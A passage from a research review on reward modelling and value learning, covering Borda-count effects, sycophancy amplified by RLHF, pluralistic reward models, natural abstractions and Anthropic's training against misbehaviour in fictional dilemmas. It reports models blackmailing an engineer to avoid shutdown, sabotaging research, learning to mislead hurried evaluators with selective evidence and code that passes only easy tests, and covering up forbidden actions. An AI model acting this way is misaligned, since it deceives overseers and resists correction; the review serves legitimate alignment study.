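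Developers of language models mostly rely on a much simpler planner. They ask annotators to compare two responses, a and b, and fit a reward model r under the Bradley-Terry assumption:

P(a preferred to b) = e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b)))

This assumes that everyone has the same values and makes random errors, more often when two responses are nearly equally good. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when that assumption is false. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

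They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This happens because the best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number (apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite), so a response that wins more often gets a higher reward.

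Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone is consistent and nobody makes a mistake.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count. B's reward works out to about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It ranks the responses B, A, C, an order no annotator holds. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models generally, where pooling the data fits an average rater who may not match any real one.

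B may still be the better choice. It is everyone's first or second option, while 40% of people like A least. Whether B is better depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't reveal. If the majority values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 and the minority values them at 0, 10 and 9, the average value is 6 for A and 9.4 for B. If the majority's values are 10, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 1, 3 and 2, the averages are 6.4 for A and 1.8 for B. Both populations produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

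In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor those answers, even though information about the grant matters far more to the minority who need it.

Under the Borda count, the reward for A relative to B also depends on which other responses happened to be in the comparisons. If the developer had never included C, A would have won with 60%. Annotators can gain by lying, too. If the majority claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, the averages would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

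Random errors are less of a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the noise, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value if hidden influences affect every response independently and in the same way.

### Agreement, length and a confident tone

Annotators sometimes approve of an answer for reasons they might not endorse, and a reward model learns those reasons too. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such reasons in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better written, and used these to predict which response the annotator chose. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although annotators also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

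They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

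Training can turn a small preference for agreement into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of training against a reward model r:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(βr(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability of response y before this training, and β is how strongly the training favours high rewards. If annotators choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, then in the simplest case every agreeing response gets a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than every correction. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so a model that originally agreed with 30% of false claims would agree with 76% of them at β = 5.

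Shapira and colleagues measured this advantage with public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts containing a false belief. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The researchers suggest that annotators favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistake. If so, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but the researchers haven't tested this.

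Two more recent studies cast doubt on how much annotators are to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each response agreed with them. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

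| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and in two of the datasets it is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena is the exception, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict, since its users judge answers to their own prompts. But the three datasets differ in many other ways. A reward model could also learn from mostly valid claims a general rule that agreement is good, and then apply it to false ones.

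Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, Olmo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most in the final stage (from 81.8% to 93.5%), which used rewards that a program can check. Sycophancy in these models may therefore have started as an author variable, learned from text and example answers in which people are polite to each other. Preference training is still part of the problem, because it could have removed the sycophancy and mostly left it in place.

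Annotators' limited time also affects what a model learns. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models against rewards that imitate human judgement, then paid people to check the answers. On questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, the share of answers people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after training with a general reward model, although the answers were barely more accurate. On programming problems, with ten minutes each, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness. People's error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

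The trained models had learned to quote evidence selectively and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The programming reward, a stand-in for human evaluation, checked only the two easiest tests because the researchers had found that people mostly wrote simple ones. The training had therefore picked out what a hurried person would conclude, much as a human simulator does. A probe that detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance on these misleading answers.

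Current reward models still have such biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a standard leaderboard:

- **Agreement:** On questions a reward model otherwise got right, it preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.
- **Confidence:** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained such a phrase, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%.
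- **Length:** An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, to the point of sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The reversed length bias probably arose because developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the annotators' preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by deleting a single direction from the activations. The same method failed for the agreement bias because it also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. Correcting one bias at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy and a preference for length occupy nearly the same part of a reward model's activations, and that training a model to exploit one also increases the other.

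Some biases in a reward model come from its pretrained language model rather than from the annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favour words related to communion, or closeness to others. The underlying language models already had the same leanings.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked whose opinions reward models reflect. She gave seven of them 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned each model's rewards for the possible answers into a distribution, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.67). The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal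 education. Describing a different group in the prompt didn't shift the models towards that group.

This doesn't show that the annotators came from those groups. The scale of a reward is arbitrary, and a reward model that gives answers similar rewards produces a nearly even distribution over them. Such a model would match whichever groups are most evenly divided, whatever their opinions. The agreement between models is still a reason to doubt that they represent everyone equally.

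### Modelling annotators separately

If the problem is pooling people with different values, developers could model each annotator separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the simplest version, which keeps a single reward function and gives each annotator j a reliability βⱼ that multiplies the difference in reward. This helps with careless annotators, but it assumes that everyone has the same underlying ranking, so in the example with A, B and C it could only treat the disagreement as noise. *PEBS* adjusts the level and scale of the rewards for each rater, and pulls the estimates for raters with little data towards the average. As long as the scale stays positive, this can't reverse anyone's ranking either.

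*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) is more flexible. It learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator n a set of weights over them:

rₙ = wₙ₁V₁ + wₙ₂V₂ + … + wₙₖVₖ

One function could rank the responses A, B, C and another B, C, A, with each annotator's weight placed on one or the other. The developer can then choose a "jury" of these personal reward models. The method assumes that a few functions cover everyone's values. It also requires a record of who made each comparison and enough comparisons from each person to estimate their weights, which may be hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a release of Chatbot Arena data with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. New users also start with no weights, a problem similar to the one in labelling tasks, where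 annotator embeddings didn't help with new people.

Other methods don't need to know which annotator made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* gives each response a range of possible values instead of one reward, and a wide range can be a sign of hidden context. They tested it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The figure was 13.4% for a distributional model that scored each response by the low end of its range, and that model's accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

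But this method treats the values of two responses as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the same people who like C least. The width of the range is also unreliable without annotators' identities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a large class of standard estimators can't consistently recover how much annotators' preferences vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gets around a related problem by adding rough quality labels for individual responses, which requires more data from people.

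Anonymous comparisons can also hide which compromise is best. If half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The response that nobody ranks last is B in the first population and A in the second. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) accepts this limit and fits a set of reward models that reproduces the splits in the data, without claiming that the models correspond to real groups.

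*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous comparisons also don't reveal why people disagree. A 60–40 split could come from two groups with firm opposing views, or from undecided people who all lean slightly the same way. Asking the same people twice would separate these cases. People with firm views would repeat their answer every time, while undecided people would do so only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. This test takes little effort, but the developer must keep track of who answered.

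Even a perfect model of each annotator would leave the developer with two decisions. One is how to combine people whose values conflict. The other is how to separate a person's values from the biases in their choices, which is the problem of the planner. A personal reward model fits all of a person's choices, including those they make because an answer flatters them or sounds confident. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, but only when the user's belief is false. Someone therefore has to know which beliefs are false and decide that people who enjoy hearing their mistakes confirmed don't really value it.

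## Whether a trained model's own concept of human values can be used

A developer might not have to describe people's biases if the model had already learned a concept of what people value. Values affect what people write, so learning such a concept in pretraining would help a model predict text, and the developer would then need labelled examples only to pick it out. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that this could happen without special effort, though Wentworth gives it only about a 10% chance.

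### From predicting people to a concept of their values

The estimate combines two claims:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Training for prediction gives many kinds of system, including neural networks, a simple internal concept of human values | about 70% |
| If a system has that concept, training on rough labels makes the system use it, and not a model of how people produced the labels | 10–20% |

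Multiplying these probabilities gives 7% to 14%. Wentworth thinks the chance of this working in the long term is perhaps half that, because the first such system would also have to design safe successors, and nobody could be sure that it had the right values.

The concept of human values has to be simple because a model can predict people perfectly without having one. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict all their choices, but it would have no variable for what they value. Someone who wanted the simulation to pursue those values would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules make up those values. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest would have no variable for trees. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often have a single neuron, or direction in their activations, that responds to trees.

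Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises everything about one part of the world that matters far away from it. A tree's height and position help predict how much shade it will cast on a house next summer. The exact positions of its molecules don't help, because random movements in the surroundings soon drown out their effects. A system with limited capacity can't keep track of every molecule, so it predicts better if it keeps the summary. Systems with different designs should therefore arrive at many of the same summaries.

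On this view, "human" is a natural abstraction, just as "tree" is, and values are part of the information in it, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. Human values seem unlikely to fit such an abstraction because evolution produced them as a jumble of rules of thumb, but evolution also produced trees, and their insides are just as messy.

One reviewer of the essay mostly agrees but thinks that natural abstractions depend on the learner's inductive bias as well as on the world. Brains and image networks both have a concept of a tree, but neither has a ready-made concept of "head or thumb but not any other body part". People can still form that concept when someone describes it, so naturalness is probably a matter of degree. The reviewer also illustrates how a few labels could be enough to identify a concept. If a stranger who doesn't speak your language points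 to two power sockets, you will assume they mean power sockets, not places where it is dangerous to put a screwdriver.

### How many labels are too many

Any data about what people want are only a proxy for what they value. Wentworth suggests that poor data might help. If the labels are noisy enough, people's real values predict them about as well as a model of the labelling process would. A system that already has a simple concept of values could then score well by using that concept, and might never learn to model the annotators, even though doing so would score slightly better. The labels would have to be good enough to pick out the concept but too noisy to reveal the labelling process. He warns that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

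This seems to conflict with the argument about the diamond in the vault, in which every predictable labelling mistake favours a model of the person who made it. A calculation with invented numbers shows when each argument is right. Suppose a system chooses between yes/no rules by how well they fit the labels and how few bits they take to specify. Its concept of human values is one of a million equally simple concepts, and each of the others disagrees with it in half of all cases. A model of the annotators takes 100 more bits to specify and differs from the value concept only in the 1% of cases where annotators make a predictable mistake. Annotators also press the wrong key at random in a fraction r of cases.

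Each case with a predictable mistake favours the annotator model by an average of

D(r) = (1 − 2r) log₂((1 − r)/r)

bits, so that model overtakes the value concept after about 100/(0.01 × D(r)) labels. The chance that one of the unrelated concepts fits n labels at least as well as the value concept is at most

(½ + √(r(1 − r)))ⁿ

and the value concept stands out once a million times this number falls below 1.

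| Random slips | Labels needed to single out the value concept | Labels after which the annotator model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 1,540 |
| 30% | 325 | 20,450 |

The size of the window in this example depends on how rare the predictable mistakes are and how much harder the annotators are to specify than their values. If annotators made predictable mistakes in 10% of cases, the upper limits would be a tenth as high. If the annotator model took only one extra bit to specify, it would win after about 15 labels in the top row, before the value concept stood out, and there would be no window. Noise doesn't create the window, because more random slips raise both limits and leave the upper one at about 60 times the lower one. Collecting fewer labels would do as much good as collecting noisier ones.

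So the argument about mistakes is right if training continues for long enough, because the advantage of modelling the annotators grows with every predictable mistake, while the number of extra bits needed to specify them stays the same. Wentworth's hope is reasonable if training stops before then. Real networks aren't trained by counting bits this way, but the student models in the weak-to-strong experiments also often did best partway through training.

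Wentworth expects most training objectives to fail, because even a little data would distinguish them from real values. Developers might still succeed by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. But then the developers' own judgement becomes the proxy, and selecting this way favours systems that only appear to work. He thinks this failure is the most likely, and nothing in the proposal would detect it.

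### Values and what people say about them

A language model probably doesn't need 100 extra bits to model annotators, because pretraining has already given it concepts of what churches, political parties and many other groups say about right and wrong. Labels come from what people say, so one of these concepts may well fit the labels better than a concept of what people value. This becomes more likely as the number of such concepts in the model grows.

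Many people say that privacy matters a great deal to them and then accept every cookie notice without reading it. Labels from a questionnaire would fit a concept of what people say about privacy, while labels from clicks would fit a concept of what people do in a hurry. If the value is how much people would care once they understood the consequences, it might fit neither set of labels very well.

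A developer could try to find the model's concepts of what people say and delete them before training on the labels. This would help only if those concepts were easier to recognise than the concept of human values. Deleting them could also do damage, because what people say is some of the best evidence about what they value, and the model may represent the two in overlapping ways.

Another possibility is to use a concept that people already talk about. The reviewer who discussed power sockets points out that a model trained on language must have some concept that matches the phrase "human values", so finding it might not require labelled examples. But people use the phrase in contradictory ways. The reviewer expects that a system maximising what the average YouTube video means by it would produce displays of virtue and loyalty to one's own group, and do little to improve the world. To this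 reviewer, narrower concepts seem more promising, such as following human norms or doing what the programmer wants. They are probably also easier to check, since a programmer can say whether a system did what was wanted, at least when the results are visible.

A second reviewer of the essay restates its main idea in terms of how much data a learner needs. If a rule is complicated to describe from scratch but short to describe using concepts the system already has, the system can learn it from far fewer labels. This part of the argument looks sound, and it doesn't depend on neural networks. But the system still needs some labels, and someone has to assume how those labels relate to people's values. Pretraining doesn't supply that assumption, just as watching someone order tea doesn't reveal how they turn preferences into choices.

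### The same concepts with different values

In a later comment on his essay, Wentworth separates the inputs to human values from the values themselves, a distinction he says nearly everyone he has talked to about the essay missed. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, meaning that people care about things such as trees, cars and other people, and not about quantum fields. He is much less confident that the values are, because they vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does.

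This considerably weakens the claim with the 70% estimate. Two neighbours who disagree about cutting down an oak may have the same concepts of the oak, the light it blocks and the birds that live in it, but give them different weight. A system that shared these concepts would understand the dispute, but it could not determine from them whose weighting to use.

Shared concepts are still useful. It is much easier to teach a system not to injure anyone if it already has concepts of people and injuries, because the labels then only have to supply the weight given to each concept. A model could also learn each culture's values separately, as it learns the beliefs of different kinds of author. But if the labels are pooled from a mixed group, a blend of those values might still fit them best.

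### Whether human values are the right target

Suppose that training did select a perfect concept of what people value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, separate the technical problem of making an AI system act on chosen values from the *normative* problem of which values to choose. They think it far from obvious that the answer is human preferences. Some people are sadists, and humanity's moral record suggests that a powerful system that did what people want could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They describe several kinds of target:

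| Kind of target | Example |
|---|---|
| Psychological | what people want, or would want if they were fully informed |
| Procedural | whatever people choose in a referendum |
| Direct normative | benefiting all sentient beings |
| Indirect normative | whatever the true moral theory endorses |

Only the psychological targets are clearly something a model could learn by predicting people. A model will also have concepts of what various philosophers call good, but these are concepts of what people say. The reviewer who mentioned power sockets considers a target close to the indirect ones: human values as an ideal philosopher would define them after very long reflection. The reviewer admits that ten examples wouldn't be enough to recognise this target.

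Dale and Saad concentrate on *evolutionary debunking arguments*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection worked like the pill, because it gave people values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some versions target particular values, such as the wish for retribution or a preference for our own species. If one of these versions is right, an accurate concept of human values includes a value that people ought to give up, and a system that used the concept would preserve the mistake.

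The most ambitious version of the argument is that all our values are mistaken beyond repair. This would also undermine the plan of telling a system to follow the true moral theory, because our judgement that the plan is right is itself one of our values.

These arguments are extremely controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge. Some philosophers reject them because they would discredit too many other beliefs. Others hold that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. On that view, a different evolutionary history would have produced different attitudes and therefore different moral facts, so the evolutionary origin of our values would give us less reason to doubt them. But debunking arguments matter in practice even if they are unsound, because a capable AI system might be persuaded by one and change its values.

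Dale and Saad see nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. But a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on any one person's preferences. They favour a parliamentary approach, which generally means giving several moral views a share of the influence. More labels wouldn't settle the dispute over whether people's moral judgements are right, since labels only record those judgements.

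### Learning ratings from human-like similarities

One part of Wentworth's argument is easier to test. It predicts that a system that already groups things as people do needs less feedback to learn what they value. For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". They asked people to rate each action's morality from 0 to 100 and to judge how similar the actions were. They also obtained similarities between the actions from 20 language models.

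A simple learning program then had to discover the human ratings, using one model's similarities between the actions as its only information about them. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose an action from a random selection and received roughly the human rating of that action as its reward. It practised on 25 of the actions and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

The program predicts the rating of a new action from the ratings of similar ones. In the simplest case it knows two ratings, y₁ and y₂, and the new action is equally similar to both. The prediction is

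ŷ = c_g (y₁ + y₂) / (σ² + c_p)

where c_g is the similarity between the new action and each known one, c_p is the similarity between the two known ones, and σ² is the similarity of an action to itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rated two thefts 30 and 20 points below average, with σ² = 1 and c_p = 0.5. If the program's similarities put a third theft at 0.6 from the others, it predicts a rating 20 points below average. If they put it at 0.15, it predicts only 5 points below and is more likely to try it.

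Programs with more human-like similarities earned higher ratings and chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, both during practice and on the new actions. As the theory predicts, getting the similarities between practised and new actions right mattered more than getting those among the practised actions right. Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. Human-like similarities significantly helped on new actions for every kind except the difficulty of an action, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it. They also rewarded the program for the number of characters in a description. Human-like similarities weren't the best choice for that, so they don't make everything easier to learn.

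This supports the idea that human-like concepts reduce the feedback needed to learn human judgements, but it doesn't test which of several concepts a system would select. The program's target was the average rating from English-speaking internet users in the United States, which is an annotator variable. A concept of what such people call moral would fit those ratings at least as well as a concept of what they value.

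### Ethical advice and test-like cases

Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas provide evidence about what training selects in a large language model. In one test, a model working on its own can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in these tests 22% of the time on average.

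| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples look much less like the tests than the other examples do. In each one, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model has no tools and doesn't face the choice itself. But training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases. Its blackmail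 rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The subject of the conversations didn't reduce misbehaviour much by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should think and act. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

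A narrow rule such as "don't take the bait in situations like this" fits the plain test-like examples perfectly. It fits the examples with reasoning less well, because it doesn't predict the reasons, and it is no use for advising somebody else. The results therefore suggest that training on reasons and advice leads the model to learn something more general than the narrow rule.

The thing selected could be a kind of character rather than a concept of human values, which would make this the benign counterpart of emergent misalignment. Some of the other results suggest this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. If a model applied the same concept of values whichever character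 it played, the name and the wording should matter less. The thing selected looks more like an author variable, the character of Claude, which the model can take on to varying degrees.

The tests also don't show whose values the character has. Blackmail is wrong according to the constitution, most people and almost any company's code of conduct, so good behaviour in the tests is consistent with all three. To tell them apart, researchers would need dilemmas in which the constitution recommends something most people would reject.

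Part of the original problem may have been a text variable. Kutasov and colleagues think that when training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on its pretraining text's portrayal of AI systems, much of which comes from science fiction in which they behave badly. The researchers generated documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that act well, and trained models on these as if they were ordinary text. With a large set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a related result on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, training models to understand the document that specifies their behaviour improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

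### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less encouraging. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment from an account of the team's plans, not a controlled comparison, but it reflects experience with newer models. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

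The two accounts are compatible. Training on advice carried over further than training on test-like cases did, but it may not have carried over everywhere, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. If character training changes behaviour only in some contexts, it has probably selected a rule tied to those contexts, or a persona the model adopts only there. A single concept of values that guided all the model's actions should have had wider effects.

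Training aimed at tests can also improve behavior beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods that improved a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations and on larger models. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. A model can learn a general rule against deception without learning what people value, so fixing such a failure is easier than what Wentworth hopes for.

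Results also differ between models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce OpenAI's finding that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improves its behaviour more broadly. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. The models may also differ in which concepts they already have.

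### Collecting data about values

Examples can also teach a model about whoever wrote them, even if each one looks harmless. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picks up in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), including confusion about the date and blackmail in a fictional dilemma. Filtering out answers that showed a trait often failed to remove it. Having a different model write the answers to some small sets of prompts removed both the confusion and the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the answers carry the traits.

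A developer who collects data about values should therefore choose the writers as carefully as the answers, and record who they were. Using several unrelated writers may help, since their peculiarities are less likely to skew the data in the same direction. This applies to human writers too, because a network can also pick up their habits.

The calculation about the window suggests spending money on reducing predictable mistakes before buying more labels. Annotators who are short of time tend to make the same mistakes, such as approving a confident answer they haven't checked. A few thousand judgements from people with the time and facts they needed could be more useful than a million quick ones, at least for a model that already has the right concept.

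Asking annotators for their reasons should also help, because a reason excludes many rules that fit the bare judgement. For example, the judgement "Don't read your sister's diary" fits rules about privacy, obeying one's parents and not getting caught. But people also give reasons that sound good and had little to do with their choice, so a dataset of reasons might select the concept of how people justify themselves. The results with Claude don't settle this for human annotators, because a model wrote the reasons and then revised them to match a written standard.

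The most useful cases are those where the rival concepts lead to different answers. For privacy, a developer could ask people how much they mind an app recording their location, watch what they choose when a notice interrupts them, and ask again after showing them a map of everywhere they went last month. If someone's three responses differ, the developer has to decide which one counts before using it as a label. The developer should then test that choice in a setting the training data left out, for example by checking whether a model that gives good advice about location data also leaves such data alone when using it would help with the model's own task.
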